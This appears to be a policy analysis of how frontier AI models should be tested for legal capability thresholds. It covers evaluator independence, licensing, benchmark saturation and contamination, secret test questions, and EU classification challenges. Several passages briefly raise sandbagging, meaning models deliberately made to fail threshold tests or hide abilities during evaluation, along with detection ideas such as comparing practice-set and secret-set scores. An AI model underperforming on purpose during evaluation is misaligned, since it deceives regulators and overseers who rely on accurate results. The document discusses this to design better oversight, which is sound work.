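| The developer | Complete | None | High | Grows with the number of models | Penalties for false statements |
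| A hired assessor | What the contract or law allows | Weak, since the developer can hire someone else | Varies widely | Small | Mostly set by contract |
| A licensed body | What the law requires | Stronger, especially if the state assigns the work | Depends on how hard the licence is to get | Barely exists yet | Loss of licence, and lawsuits unless the law bars them |
| A government institute | By legal power or invitation | Strong towards developers, weaker towards ministers | High in a few fields, such as hacking | Limited by budget and salaries | Usually hard to sue |

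### The developer and the assessors it hires

Self-testing is the only arrangement that could cover every new model today. A developer's engineers know best how to bring out what a model can do, but they have a motive not to when the model is close to a legal threshold. A penalty for lying only partly solves this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for a knowingly false statement in a model's transparency report, but a developer that ran a weak test and accurately reported the low score would not have made a false statement.

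The bill would also require "large frontier developers" to have an annual outside audit. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the company chooses the auditor, so it can hire a more agreeable one the following year. The auditor has access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the company may require it to work on site and restrict its note-taking.

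This audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 likewise requires annual compliance audits, according to *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A capability trigger instead requires a finding about what a model can do, and an auditor who is good at checking procedures may be poor at producing one.

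### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, likens them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

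In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The heavy redactions in its November assessment also suggest that even a right to make only narrow redactions can remove a lot. Anthropic said that the redacted evidence could accelerate other developers. That may justify withholding it from the public, but it does not justify withholding it from a regulator, and a private agreement gives a regulator no right to see it.

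California's AB 1 would require developers that meet the bill's $100 million spending test to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). The state's emergency services office could also issue emergency orders, for example to make a company disclose information about a serious incident.

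The idea came partly from the governor's office. Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 carries out the recommendations of the administration's recent report and in some places goes further.

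The bill's main advantage over the voluntary agreements is that the state assigns evaluators, so a company cannot pick a lenient one. However, a small developer with an unexpectedly capable model would have no embedded evaluator. A capability trigger is meant to find such models, so they would have to be tested some other way.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require a second kind of review for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that it only uses internally. The process would run as follows:

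1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix.
3. The verifier has seven days to say whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its response and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If new information or "emergent model capabilities" undermine an earlier finding, the verifier must report again within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

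These rules are better suited to a legal trigger than either voluntary agreement is. The government receives the report at the same time as the company, so the company cannot delay it. The company has to justify each redaction in the public version, and if an attorney general considers one too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding.

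The liability rules are less well designed. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity could attract new firms to a market where one mistake might otherwise bankrupt them. But it appears to cover only harm from dangers the verifier missed, so a developer that lost money because a verifier wrongly found its model dangerous could still try to sue. That would give a verifier worried about lawsuits a reason to find less danger. A law that uses verifiers' scores as a trigger should therefore protect honest mistakes whether they overstate or understate the danger. Verifiers would still have some reason to be careful, because they could lose their licences.

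In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Accounting Today), Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The complaint about independence has some merit because the developer still hires its own verifier. As for records, the bill requires the developer and the verifier to keep reports and supporting material for five years, but a verifier that arrives after a test can examine only what the developer chose to record.

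The House referred the bill to two committees in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill's third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits and independent verification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If passed in this form, it would probably block AB 1's embedded evaluators.

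### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In an accompanying framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the company suggested "exploring a licensing system" for evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds.

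The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, did not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

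One reasonable argument for waiting to license evaluators is that the field is young, and early licences could protect the few existing organisations and their current methods. But licensing matters more when a test result triggers regulation than when it only appears in a published review. Readers can ignore a poor review, but an inaccurate result that the law relies on could leave a dangerous model unregulated.

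### Government testers

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and set a deadline. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

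Even so, the Commission waited months for access to an Anthropic model. The delay is weak evidence of how well the fines work, because they are so new. It more strongly suggests that a regulator without standing access can lose a lot of time. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, so a test that starts half a year late may measure a model that its developer has already retired.

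Article 92 is also poorly suited to deciding which models the law covers. The Commission can use it to investigate systemic risks from models already in the systemic-risk class, or to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient. To test an unclassified model, the Commission would probably have to argue that it was checking whether the developer had failed in its duty to notify. A law with a capability trigger could avoid this problem by explicitly allowing the regulator to test any model that might be near the threshold.

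Embedded evaluations could remove the wait for access. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has invited people to sign up for a workshop on them.

A government institute can be as skilled as any private evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute builds some of the hardest hacking tests, although a setup error in its December test shows that its work also needs checking. US government testers could examine DeepSeek's models without the company's permission because anyone can download them, but they need legal authority or an invitation to test a model that a company uses only internally.

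### What accreditation would require

An accreditor needs an agreed method to check evaluators against, and no such method exists yet for testing a model's capabilities. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures. A company with excellent procedures could still get a wrong score on a capability test, so this certification doesn't show that its scores are accurate.

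In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with standards for verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. The July version of SB 813 required a seven-member commission by July 2027. The commission would publish standards for audits and procedures for suspending an auditor's registration, and review them every year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have all the expertise needed, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The objection is fair for standards covering all of AI, from medicine to finance, but a standard for a dozen capability tests would be a much smaller job. A process lasting many years would also produce methods for testing models no longer in use.

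Accreditors in other fields also use proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. AI evaluators could do the same with one model. Suppose the model scores about 50% on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions, and half the variance in its score comes from its answers changing between runs. If two evaluators each ran the whole test once, their scores should differ by less than 7 percentage points about 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest they ran the test differently. To check skill as well as consistency, an accreditor could train a model to hide a known ability and see which evaluators found it.

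The FRONTIER Act does not mention a practical exam for evaluators. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would then decide whether the plan was adequate and the applicant independent. An evaluator with a good plan could therefore get a licence even if it was bad at testing, although the bill gives the Under Secretary enough discretion to add an exam. The government would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete.

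Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover people as well as money. The bill would make verifiers disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The field is small, and people change jobs within it quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists more than a dozen writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state's emergency services office. Those moves were not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to report a finding that would hurt that company. A waiting period would help, though it would also deter some good candidates.

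Evaluators may also need security clearance, because a biology or hacking test can involve information that would help an attacker, and an embedded evaluator may have access to the model's weights. The bill's licensing requirements do not include clearance, although the Under Secretary could probably add it. Clearance can take months and is often unavailable to foreign nationals, so requiring it would make evaluators even scarcer.

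### Whether there are enough evaluators

The Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. These groups oppose audit requirements, so they have a reason to exaggerate, but other evidence suggests a shortage too. The same evaluator, METR, is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* supports California's approach but concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many licensed verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

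Nobody has published a reliable count of qualified evaluators, but a rough calculation shows how much the number needed depends on the trigger. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a thorough test takes six people that long, one team can complete four a year.

| Models to test each year | Teams | People |
|---|---|---|
| 15, roughly the yearly number Kumar and Manning forecast near the largest training run | 4 | 24 |
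| 55, if cheap screening removes two-thirds of the models in the row below | 14 | 84 |
| 165, their median forecast of all models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 | 42 | 252 |

METR was studying a whole company's research, so a routine test of one model should take less time, though a model may need separate specialists for biology, hacking and AI research. Even so, the table suggests that the shortage is a strong objection to testing every model thoroughly but a much weaker one to testing those near the line. Twenty-four people is a manageable number, though they would be hard to hire because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

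Screening keeps the number of models that licensed evaluators must test manageable, but it leaves the first test to the developer. A regulator could require developers to keep full records of these first tests and have a government institute repeat a few, chosen at random. Licensed evaluators would then concentrate on models that scored close to the threshold or whose records looked suspicious.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by not requiring a very large developer to have a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. This avoids requiring something companies cannot buy, but if no suitable verifier applied for a license, the requirement would never take effect. Under a capability trigger, a model that failed the screening could instead be covered until an evaluator was free to test it. Developers would then have a reason to help train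 and fund more evaluators, because a shortage would keep their models under regulation for longer.

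## Replacing tests that models have outgrown

Within about a year of the Joint Research Centre's six-benchmark proposal, Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, had stopped running three of the six on new models because it considered them saturated. A law that relies on benchmarks needs a way to replace them, and most legal procedures move more slowly than models improve.

### Where the six benchmarks stand

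The scores below for MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and SWE-bench Verified are from Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), *GPQA Diamond* (2026) and *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The HumanEval scores are from CodeSOTA, a site that compiles published results. The last row uses the leaderboard of *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). In this test, an AI agent enters old machine-learning competitions, and its score is the share in which it would have won a medal. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose the "Lite" version, which has 22 of the 75 competitions.

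| Benchmark | Three best scores (%) | Date | Third place below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | September 2026 | 8.5 points |
| GPQA-diamond | 95.5, 95.2, 94.7 | September 2026 | 5.3 points |
| MATH-level-5 | 98.1, 98.1, 97.9 | Models from August 2025 | 2.2 points |
| HumanEval | 97.3, 96.3, 96.3 | March–April 2026 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0, 96.4, 96.2 | September 2026 | 3.8 points |
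| MLE-bench Lite | 90.9, 80.3, 80.3 | February 2026 | 19.7 points |

The study's saturation rule requires the third-place score to be within one point of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, no test in the table meets that requirement, not even the three that Vals AI has abandoned. The study lets the regulator lower the ceiling when some questions are faulty. If the regulator used the best score in each row as the ceiling, every test except MLE-bench would count as saturated. But the best score so far is a poor estimate of the ceiling, since Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA-diamond, which is higher than the best score in the table for that test.

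Scores rose quickly. In the study's data from early 2025, the best GPQA-diamond score was 71.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best models of February 2026 solved about 79% of the tasks, and by September Claude Opus 5 solved 97%. A legislature that chose this test in February would have had about 21 points left for measuring further progress, but only three by September.

MLE-bench has the most room left for higher scores, but it is also expensive. Its recommended set-up allows 24 hours per competition and three repetitions, so the Lite version alone can take 22 × 24 × 3 = 1,584 hours on a graphics chip, which would probably exceed the study's $1,000 guideline. The room for higher scores also will not last long. The best agent of October 2024 won medals in 17% of all 75 competitions, while *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76% in November 2026, from a single run with 48 hours per competition.

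### What a saturated test can still do

Regulators can still use a saturated test to enforce a fixed threshold well below the best models' scores. Vals AI's scores on GPQA-diamond range from 27% to 95%, so the test easily separates a leading model from a weak one. A threshold at GPT-4o's level falls in the middle of that range, and the dozens of models scoring above 90% don't affect whether a model near the threshold passes it.

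Close scores make it hard to set a threshold that has to follow the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the threshold to fall between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. On Vals AI's GPQA-diamond list, first and tenth place are 2.3 points apart, or four to five questions out of 198. Two models scoring near 95% would have to differ by about 4.3 points for an ordinary comparison to separate them with 95% confidence. The regulator could set a threshold among those ten models, but chance would largely determine which ones it covered.

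The study's four-test index has the same problem because its maximum is 4.90. GPT-5 scores roughly 3.94 by the study's formula, which leaves only 0.96 for stronger models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* ranks the model first of 136 at its release in August 2025 but 71st of 242 now, with a score of 150 on an index where the best model has 173. A model with the best known result on all four tests would reach only about 4.48 on the study's index.

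Adding the agent tests would help for a while because they still separate leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Vals AI's GPQA-diamond list but solved only 78.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, far behind Claude Opus 5. The study's saturation rule is too slow for a moving threshold, because leading models can become indistinguishable long before they come within a point of the ceiling. A better rule would retire a test once the gaps between the leading models are smaller than its measurement error.

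Replacements will be harder to find than the original six tests were. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and argues that the usual kind of benchmark is obsolete. Benchmarks of that kind had text-only tasks that were easy to grade and took experts a few hours at most, and experts outperformed the models on them. New tests have to give up at least one of these features, which generally makes them slower and more expensive to create.

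Tests used as legal triggers should above all stay easy to grade, because a developer can dispute a judge's opinion of an essay much more easily than a wrong number. Tests with images are one option. In an informal trial at Epoch AI, the best models scored only about 40% when matching furniture parts to the steps of an assembly manual. Unsolved mathematics problems are another option, if a computer can check the answers.

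### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the score partly measures memory. All six benchmarks are public, so contamination is hard to avoid without switching to secret questions.

The SWE-bench Verified scores are suspiciously high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. If models could not solve those tasks fairly, a legitimate score could not exceed 90–95%, yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97%. The tasks come from software projects whose code is public, and the model may have learned the expected fixes from that code. But Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, or some faulty tasks may still be solvable, so the score alone does not prove that the model had seen the fixes.

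Answers can also leak through the test materials. *MLE-Bench* lists four competitions whose files reveal the answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. One asks whether requests for free pizza succeeded, but its data include the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. Because the full benchmark has 75 competitions, exploiting all four leaks could add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's score. The highest score on the leaderboard is 77.8% among agents whose developers acknowledge using leaked answers and 61.3% among the rest. The four known leaks therefore cannot explain the whole 16.5-point gap.

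Wrong answer keys and badly worded questions are common too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used benchmarks that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% in MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A model that answered every valid GSM8K question correctly could score anywhere from 58% to 100%, depending on how many of its other answers matched the key.

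Contamination distorts a fixed threshold more than faulty questions do. A wrong answer key affects the new model and the reference model in similar ways, so much of the error cancels out. Contamination mostly raises the scores of newer models, whose developers collected data after the questions had spread across the web. The reference model's score doesn't change, so the law gradually starts to cover weaker models than the legislature intended.

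Safeguards can distort a test as well. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the science questions in GPQA-diamond, and Vals AI passed those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score was 93.2% with the older model's answers included and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures Claude Fable 5's scientific knowledge. The difference between them is 1.23 on the study's index, which is more than the distance between GPT-5 and a perfect score.

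### How long the law takes to change a test

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. Few legal procedures are that fast. The times below are approximate.

| Procedure | Who changes the test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amending a statute that names the test | The legislature | Seven months at best, often years |
| Delegated act under the EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months for objections, plus drafting and consultation |
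| Agency rulemaking | A regulator | Often a year or more |
| Reference to an outside standard "as amended" | Whoever publishes the standard | Weeks for a private index, about three years for an ISO standard |
| Periodic review, as in SB 53 | An agency recommends and the legislature decides | A yearly report, then a new bill |

Naming a test in the statute gives developers the most certainty, but it is a poor choice for a test that saturates within a year, because replacing the test requires another bill. California's SB 1047 took about seven months to reach the governor after it was introduced.

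**Delegated acts** let the European Commission change certain parts of a law without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to use them to amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technology changes. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If tests were replaced every six months, the Commission would have at most three months to choose new ones, consult experts and draft the act.

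The Commission may not need a delegated act for every change. Article 51(1) does not name the tools for assessing high-impact capabilities, so the Commission could argue that replacing a benchmark only changes the tool. A developer might answer that the choice of benchmark decides who is regulated and so belongs in a formal act. The developer could also argue against an outdated test, because AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk.

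In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before the rule becomes final. California requires a comment period of at least 45 days and generally gives the agency a year to finish the rule. A legislature could shorten this process for technical updates by fixing the level of capability in the statute and letting the agency publish the list of tests after a brief consultation. The agency could then replace an outdated test quickly but could not use the replacement to raise or lower that level.

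If a private organisation maintains the outside standard, the fastest option is for the law to refer to that standard "as amended". Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index replaced three tests that models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 4.3.2 had ten tests and covered "mathematics, science, coding, and reasoning", whereas version 5.0.2, described in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, has nine and covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A law tied to this index would have come to rely on different tests without any public authority approving the change. US federal rules avoid this by incorporating only a specific edition of an outside standard, but adopting each new edition then requires a new rule.

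SB 53's review is the weakest of these updating procedures. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers need to change, but only the legislature can change them.

This slowness matters more if the line moves, because a moving line probably needs new tests every six months, given how quickly scores on SWE-bench Verified neared the maximum. If the line were fixed at GPT-4o's level, the regulator could keep the same tests for years and replace them only when contamination or faulty questions became serious. Frequent changes also make planning harder, because a developer could start training under one set of tests and finish under another. The law could let the developer use, for a limited time, the set that was in force when it notified the regulator.

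### Keeping the line in place when the test changes

To replace a test without moving a fixed line, the regulator has to find the score on the new test that represents the same ability. The direct method is to run a group of models on both tests. If models that score 60% on the old test average 35% on the new one, a line at 60% becomes a line at 35%. A joint scale such as Epoch AI's index does the same for many tests at once. Either way, the regulator needs to run old models, so it should secure access to them before developers retire them.

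Linking works badly if the new test is much too hard for models near the line. GPT-4o won medals in about four, three or one of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions (18.6%, 12.1% or 4.6%), depending on which agent software it used. A regulator that used GPT-4o as its reference model would have almost no basis for choosing which of those scores to use as the line. It should keep an easier test for linking, even after the best models have saturated that test.

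Joint scales have wide margins of error as well. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6, with a range of 152.3 to 163.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3, with a range of 153.5 to 163.9. Small changes in the set of tests could easily reverse their order.

Some models will therefore change status even though neither the model nor the intended line has changed. Suppose a model scored 62% on the old test, just above the old line, and 31% on the new test, four points below the new line. If scores on the new test typically differ by five points from what the old test would predict, this shortfall is weak evidence that the model should never have been covered.

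The law could require stronger evidence before changing a model's status. With a margin of twice the typical difference, a covered model would become exempt only if it scored below 25%, and an exempt model would become covered only if it scored above 45%. This is unfair to some developers, since a new model that scores 34% would be exempt while an older one with the same score would stay covered. The unfairness would fade as companies retired their older models, and it seems better than having duties switch on and off with each revision.

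A developer whose model enters the category because of a new test has usually done nothing wrong. It should get time to prepare audits and reports, and should not face penalties for the period when the model was exempt. Security measures should start sooner if the new test has revealed a dangerous ability that the old one missed.

Each decision about a model also needs to record the exact version of the test. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated software for checking the answers, so the same work could receive a different score. *MLE-Bench* postponed repairs to its faulty competitions to keep its existing leaderboard valid, and plans to label scores from the repaired version separately. A regulator could label versions in the same way, but it should not delay repairs to a test that is still used to decide which models the law covers.

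## Secret test questions and the right to challenge a result

A regulator can largely avoid contamination by keeping its test questions secret. Secrecy also stops a developer near the legal threshold from training its model to get those particular questions wrong. But people are entitled to know the rules that bind them, and a company will struggle to contest a result if it isn't allowed to see the questions.

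Hobbhahn and colleagues chose public questions so that developers could test their own models. The US government has chosen far more secrecy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The think tank IAPS points out that the order does not specify which factors will determine that level or how much the public will learn about them. The process is officially voluntary for developers, which makes the secrecy easier to defend. In a binding law, a secret threshold would be a far more serious problem than secret questions.

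### What a regulator can publish

| Part of the test | Public? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and topics tested | Yes | Developers need to know what the law is measuring |
| Scoring method and threshold | Yes | Without them, nobody can tell where the line is |
| Tools, attempts and token budget | Yes | Developers can then run the same procedure themselves |
| Sample questions | Yes, except dangerous ones | They show the style and difficulty |
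| Live questions and answers | Only after their last use | Developers could train on them |

The fair-notice argument is strongest when the rule itself is secret. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that an unpublished list of items banned from aircraft cabins could not bind passengers. The case involved a man who had to leave a plane because of his tennis rackets and could not look up what was on the list. A secret capability threshold would have the same defect. A secret question is easier to justify because it only tests whether a model meets a published rule.

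Examiners who license doctors and lawyers publish the syllabus, some sample questions and the pass mark, but keep the live questions secret. Candidates still know what to study. A developer needs to predict roughly how its model will score so that it can budget for audits or decide what to build, and it too can do this without seeing the live questions.

The comparison with exams is limited because examiners can try out their questions on thousands of people, whereas a regulator may be able to try its questions on only a few dozen models. Secrecy also hides bad questions. Reviewers found the invalid questions in GSM8K and other public benchmarks because they could read them. A regulator that keeps its questions secret would have to pay independent specialists to check them before use.

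A public practice set of the same size and difficulty as the secret test would give developers most of the notice they need. Suppose each set has 200 questions and a model can answer about half of all such questions. Its scores on the two sets would differ by less than 10 percentage points about 95% of the time. A developer whose model scores 15 points below the threshold on the practice set can be fairly confident that the law will not cover it, but one whose model scores three points below should prepare for either result.

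A larger gap between the two scores would be informative too. If the model does much better on the practice set, its training data probably included those questions. If it does much worse, someone may have trained it to fail them.

The law could also let a developer ask for an early ruling. Under the executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as a covered frontier model. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so the developer could not insist on an answer or contest it.

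Test questions are hard to keep secret once testing begins. If an evaluator runs the test on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record every question. The regulator would have to use computers that the developer cannot monitor, or treat each question as usable only once. If it chose single-use questions, it could publish them after the test so that outsiders could check their quality.

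### The closest precedent: bank stress tests

Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much money every large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must legally hold. The Fed published the recession scenario but not its full loss models. Banks therefore knew the test questions but not the full scoring method, the reverse of an AI test that keeps its questions secret.

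In December 2024 several business groups sued the Fed. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they argued that the test's lack of transparency violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how agencies make rules. One complaint was that the hidden models produced volatile results. The Fed announced the same month that it would change the test. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

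Under its October 2025 proposals, the Fed would publish the models' equations, variables and assumptions and invite public comment on them. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, explains that the public could also comment on later material changes and on each year's scenarios. The Fed's governors approved the proposals six to one, with Michael Barr, the previous vice chair for supervision, dissenting.

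GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics fear banks will game the published models. The worry is reasonable because a bank that knows the model underestimates losses on one type of loan could make more of those loans, lowering its capital requirement while taking on more risk.

Progress has been slow. The Fed extended the comment period, and in February 2026 the securities industry association SIFMA and other groups were still filing a joint response (SIFMA, 2026). That month the Fed finalised the scenarios for its 2026 test, but the disclosure framework remained open for comment, according to Hintze (2026).

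An AI regulator could avoid much of this dispute by publishing its scoring method from the start. This would carry some risk of gaming, because a developer just above the line would know which skill it could most easily weaken. But if the model actually became worse at that skill, customers would get a worse product, and hiding the skill only during the test would be sandbagging, which a law can prohibit separately. Publishing the live questions would be far riskier. The Fed's experience is weaker evidence of what the law requires, because the Fed made its proposals to fulfill its own commitment, not to comply with a court order.

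### Challenging a classification under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online copy of the Act's text as of July 2026, sets out how a model enters the systemic-risk class and how its developer can object.

1. The developer notifies the Commission, within two weeks, that its model has or will have high-impact capabilities.
2. With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
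3. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, it rejects them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model.
4. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
5. The developer of a model designated in this way can request a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.
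6. The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The Commission must take a request for reassessment into account but can decide not to reassess. Six months is also long enough for a designation to outlast the model's commercial life.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer the developer's arguments and does not specify whether the extra duties apply in the meantime. The Commission counts a model as in the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, so a developer that waited for an answer before complying would take a considerable risk.

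The procedure is also an awkward way to dispute a test score. The arguments in step 2 are for a developer that accepts that its model meets the condition but denies that the model is dangerous. A developer that thinks the test overstated its model's ability, for example because of measurement error near the threshold, would claim that the condition was never met and that it had nothing to notify. The Commission could still designate the model, and the two sides would argue about the score only after that decision. Article 52 gives the developer no right to a retest or to the records of the Commission's own tests.

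### How heavy the burden can be: ByteDance

Courts have not yet interpreted this part of the AI Act, but they have ruled on very similar wording in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", which has extra duties, if it passes numerical thresholds. The company can still submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper.

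TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, well above the threshold of 45 million. Its owner, ByteDance, also passed the threshold of €75 billion in company value. ByteDance argued that most of this value came from China, that its European revenue was low, and that many TikTok users also used rival platforms.

*Bytedance v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2024) records how quickly the Commission decided. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and received its preliminary views on 26 July. The company replied a week later, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September without opening the fuller investigation that the Digital Markets Act allows.

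ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to obtain that investigation. The General Court disagreed and put the burden of proof on the company, which had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments called the presumption into question. The judges derived this standard mainly from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA.

ByteDance lost even though the judges found mistakes in the Commission's reasoning. They thought the Commission had been wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low European revenue as irrelevant. The Commission had also failed to tell the company that it believed ByteDance had an "ecosystem" of linked services, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains. But the Commission's other grounds were enough to support the decision on their own. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release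 *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the judges found that the errors did not affect whether the decision was lawful.

In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing ByteDance's appeal. Under Biondi's version of the standard, quoted by Schrepel (2026) in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi added that if a company meets this standard, the Commission must open an investigation and cannot simply reject the arguments. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court.

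That protection could be valuable, because the investigation seems to decide most cases. According to Wolters Kluwer, every company whose rebuttal led to an investigation kept its service out of the regime, including Apple with iMessage and Microsoft with its Edge browser. Samsung's browser stayed out without an investigation. A rival can still challenge a successful rebuttal, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*, reports that Opera, a competing browser maker, went to court to have Edge designated and lost.

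An AI developer could face a harder task than ByteDance did, for three reasons:

- **It has less time.** Under the DMA a company has two months to notify, while the AI Act allows two weeks. Biondi thinks all rebuttal evidence must come with the notification, and the General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that ByteDance had not first given the Commission. If the same rules applied to AI, a developer would have to finish its tests before or during those two weeks, although the EU's own Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
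- **It has no second stage.** Article 52 does not provide for a fuller investigation when the arguments are strong but incomplete.
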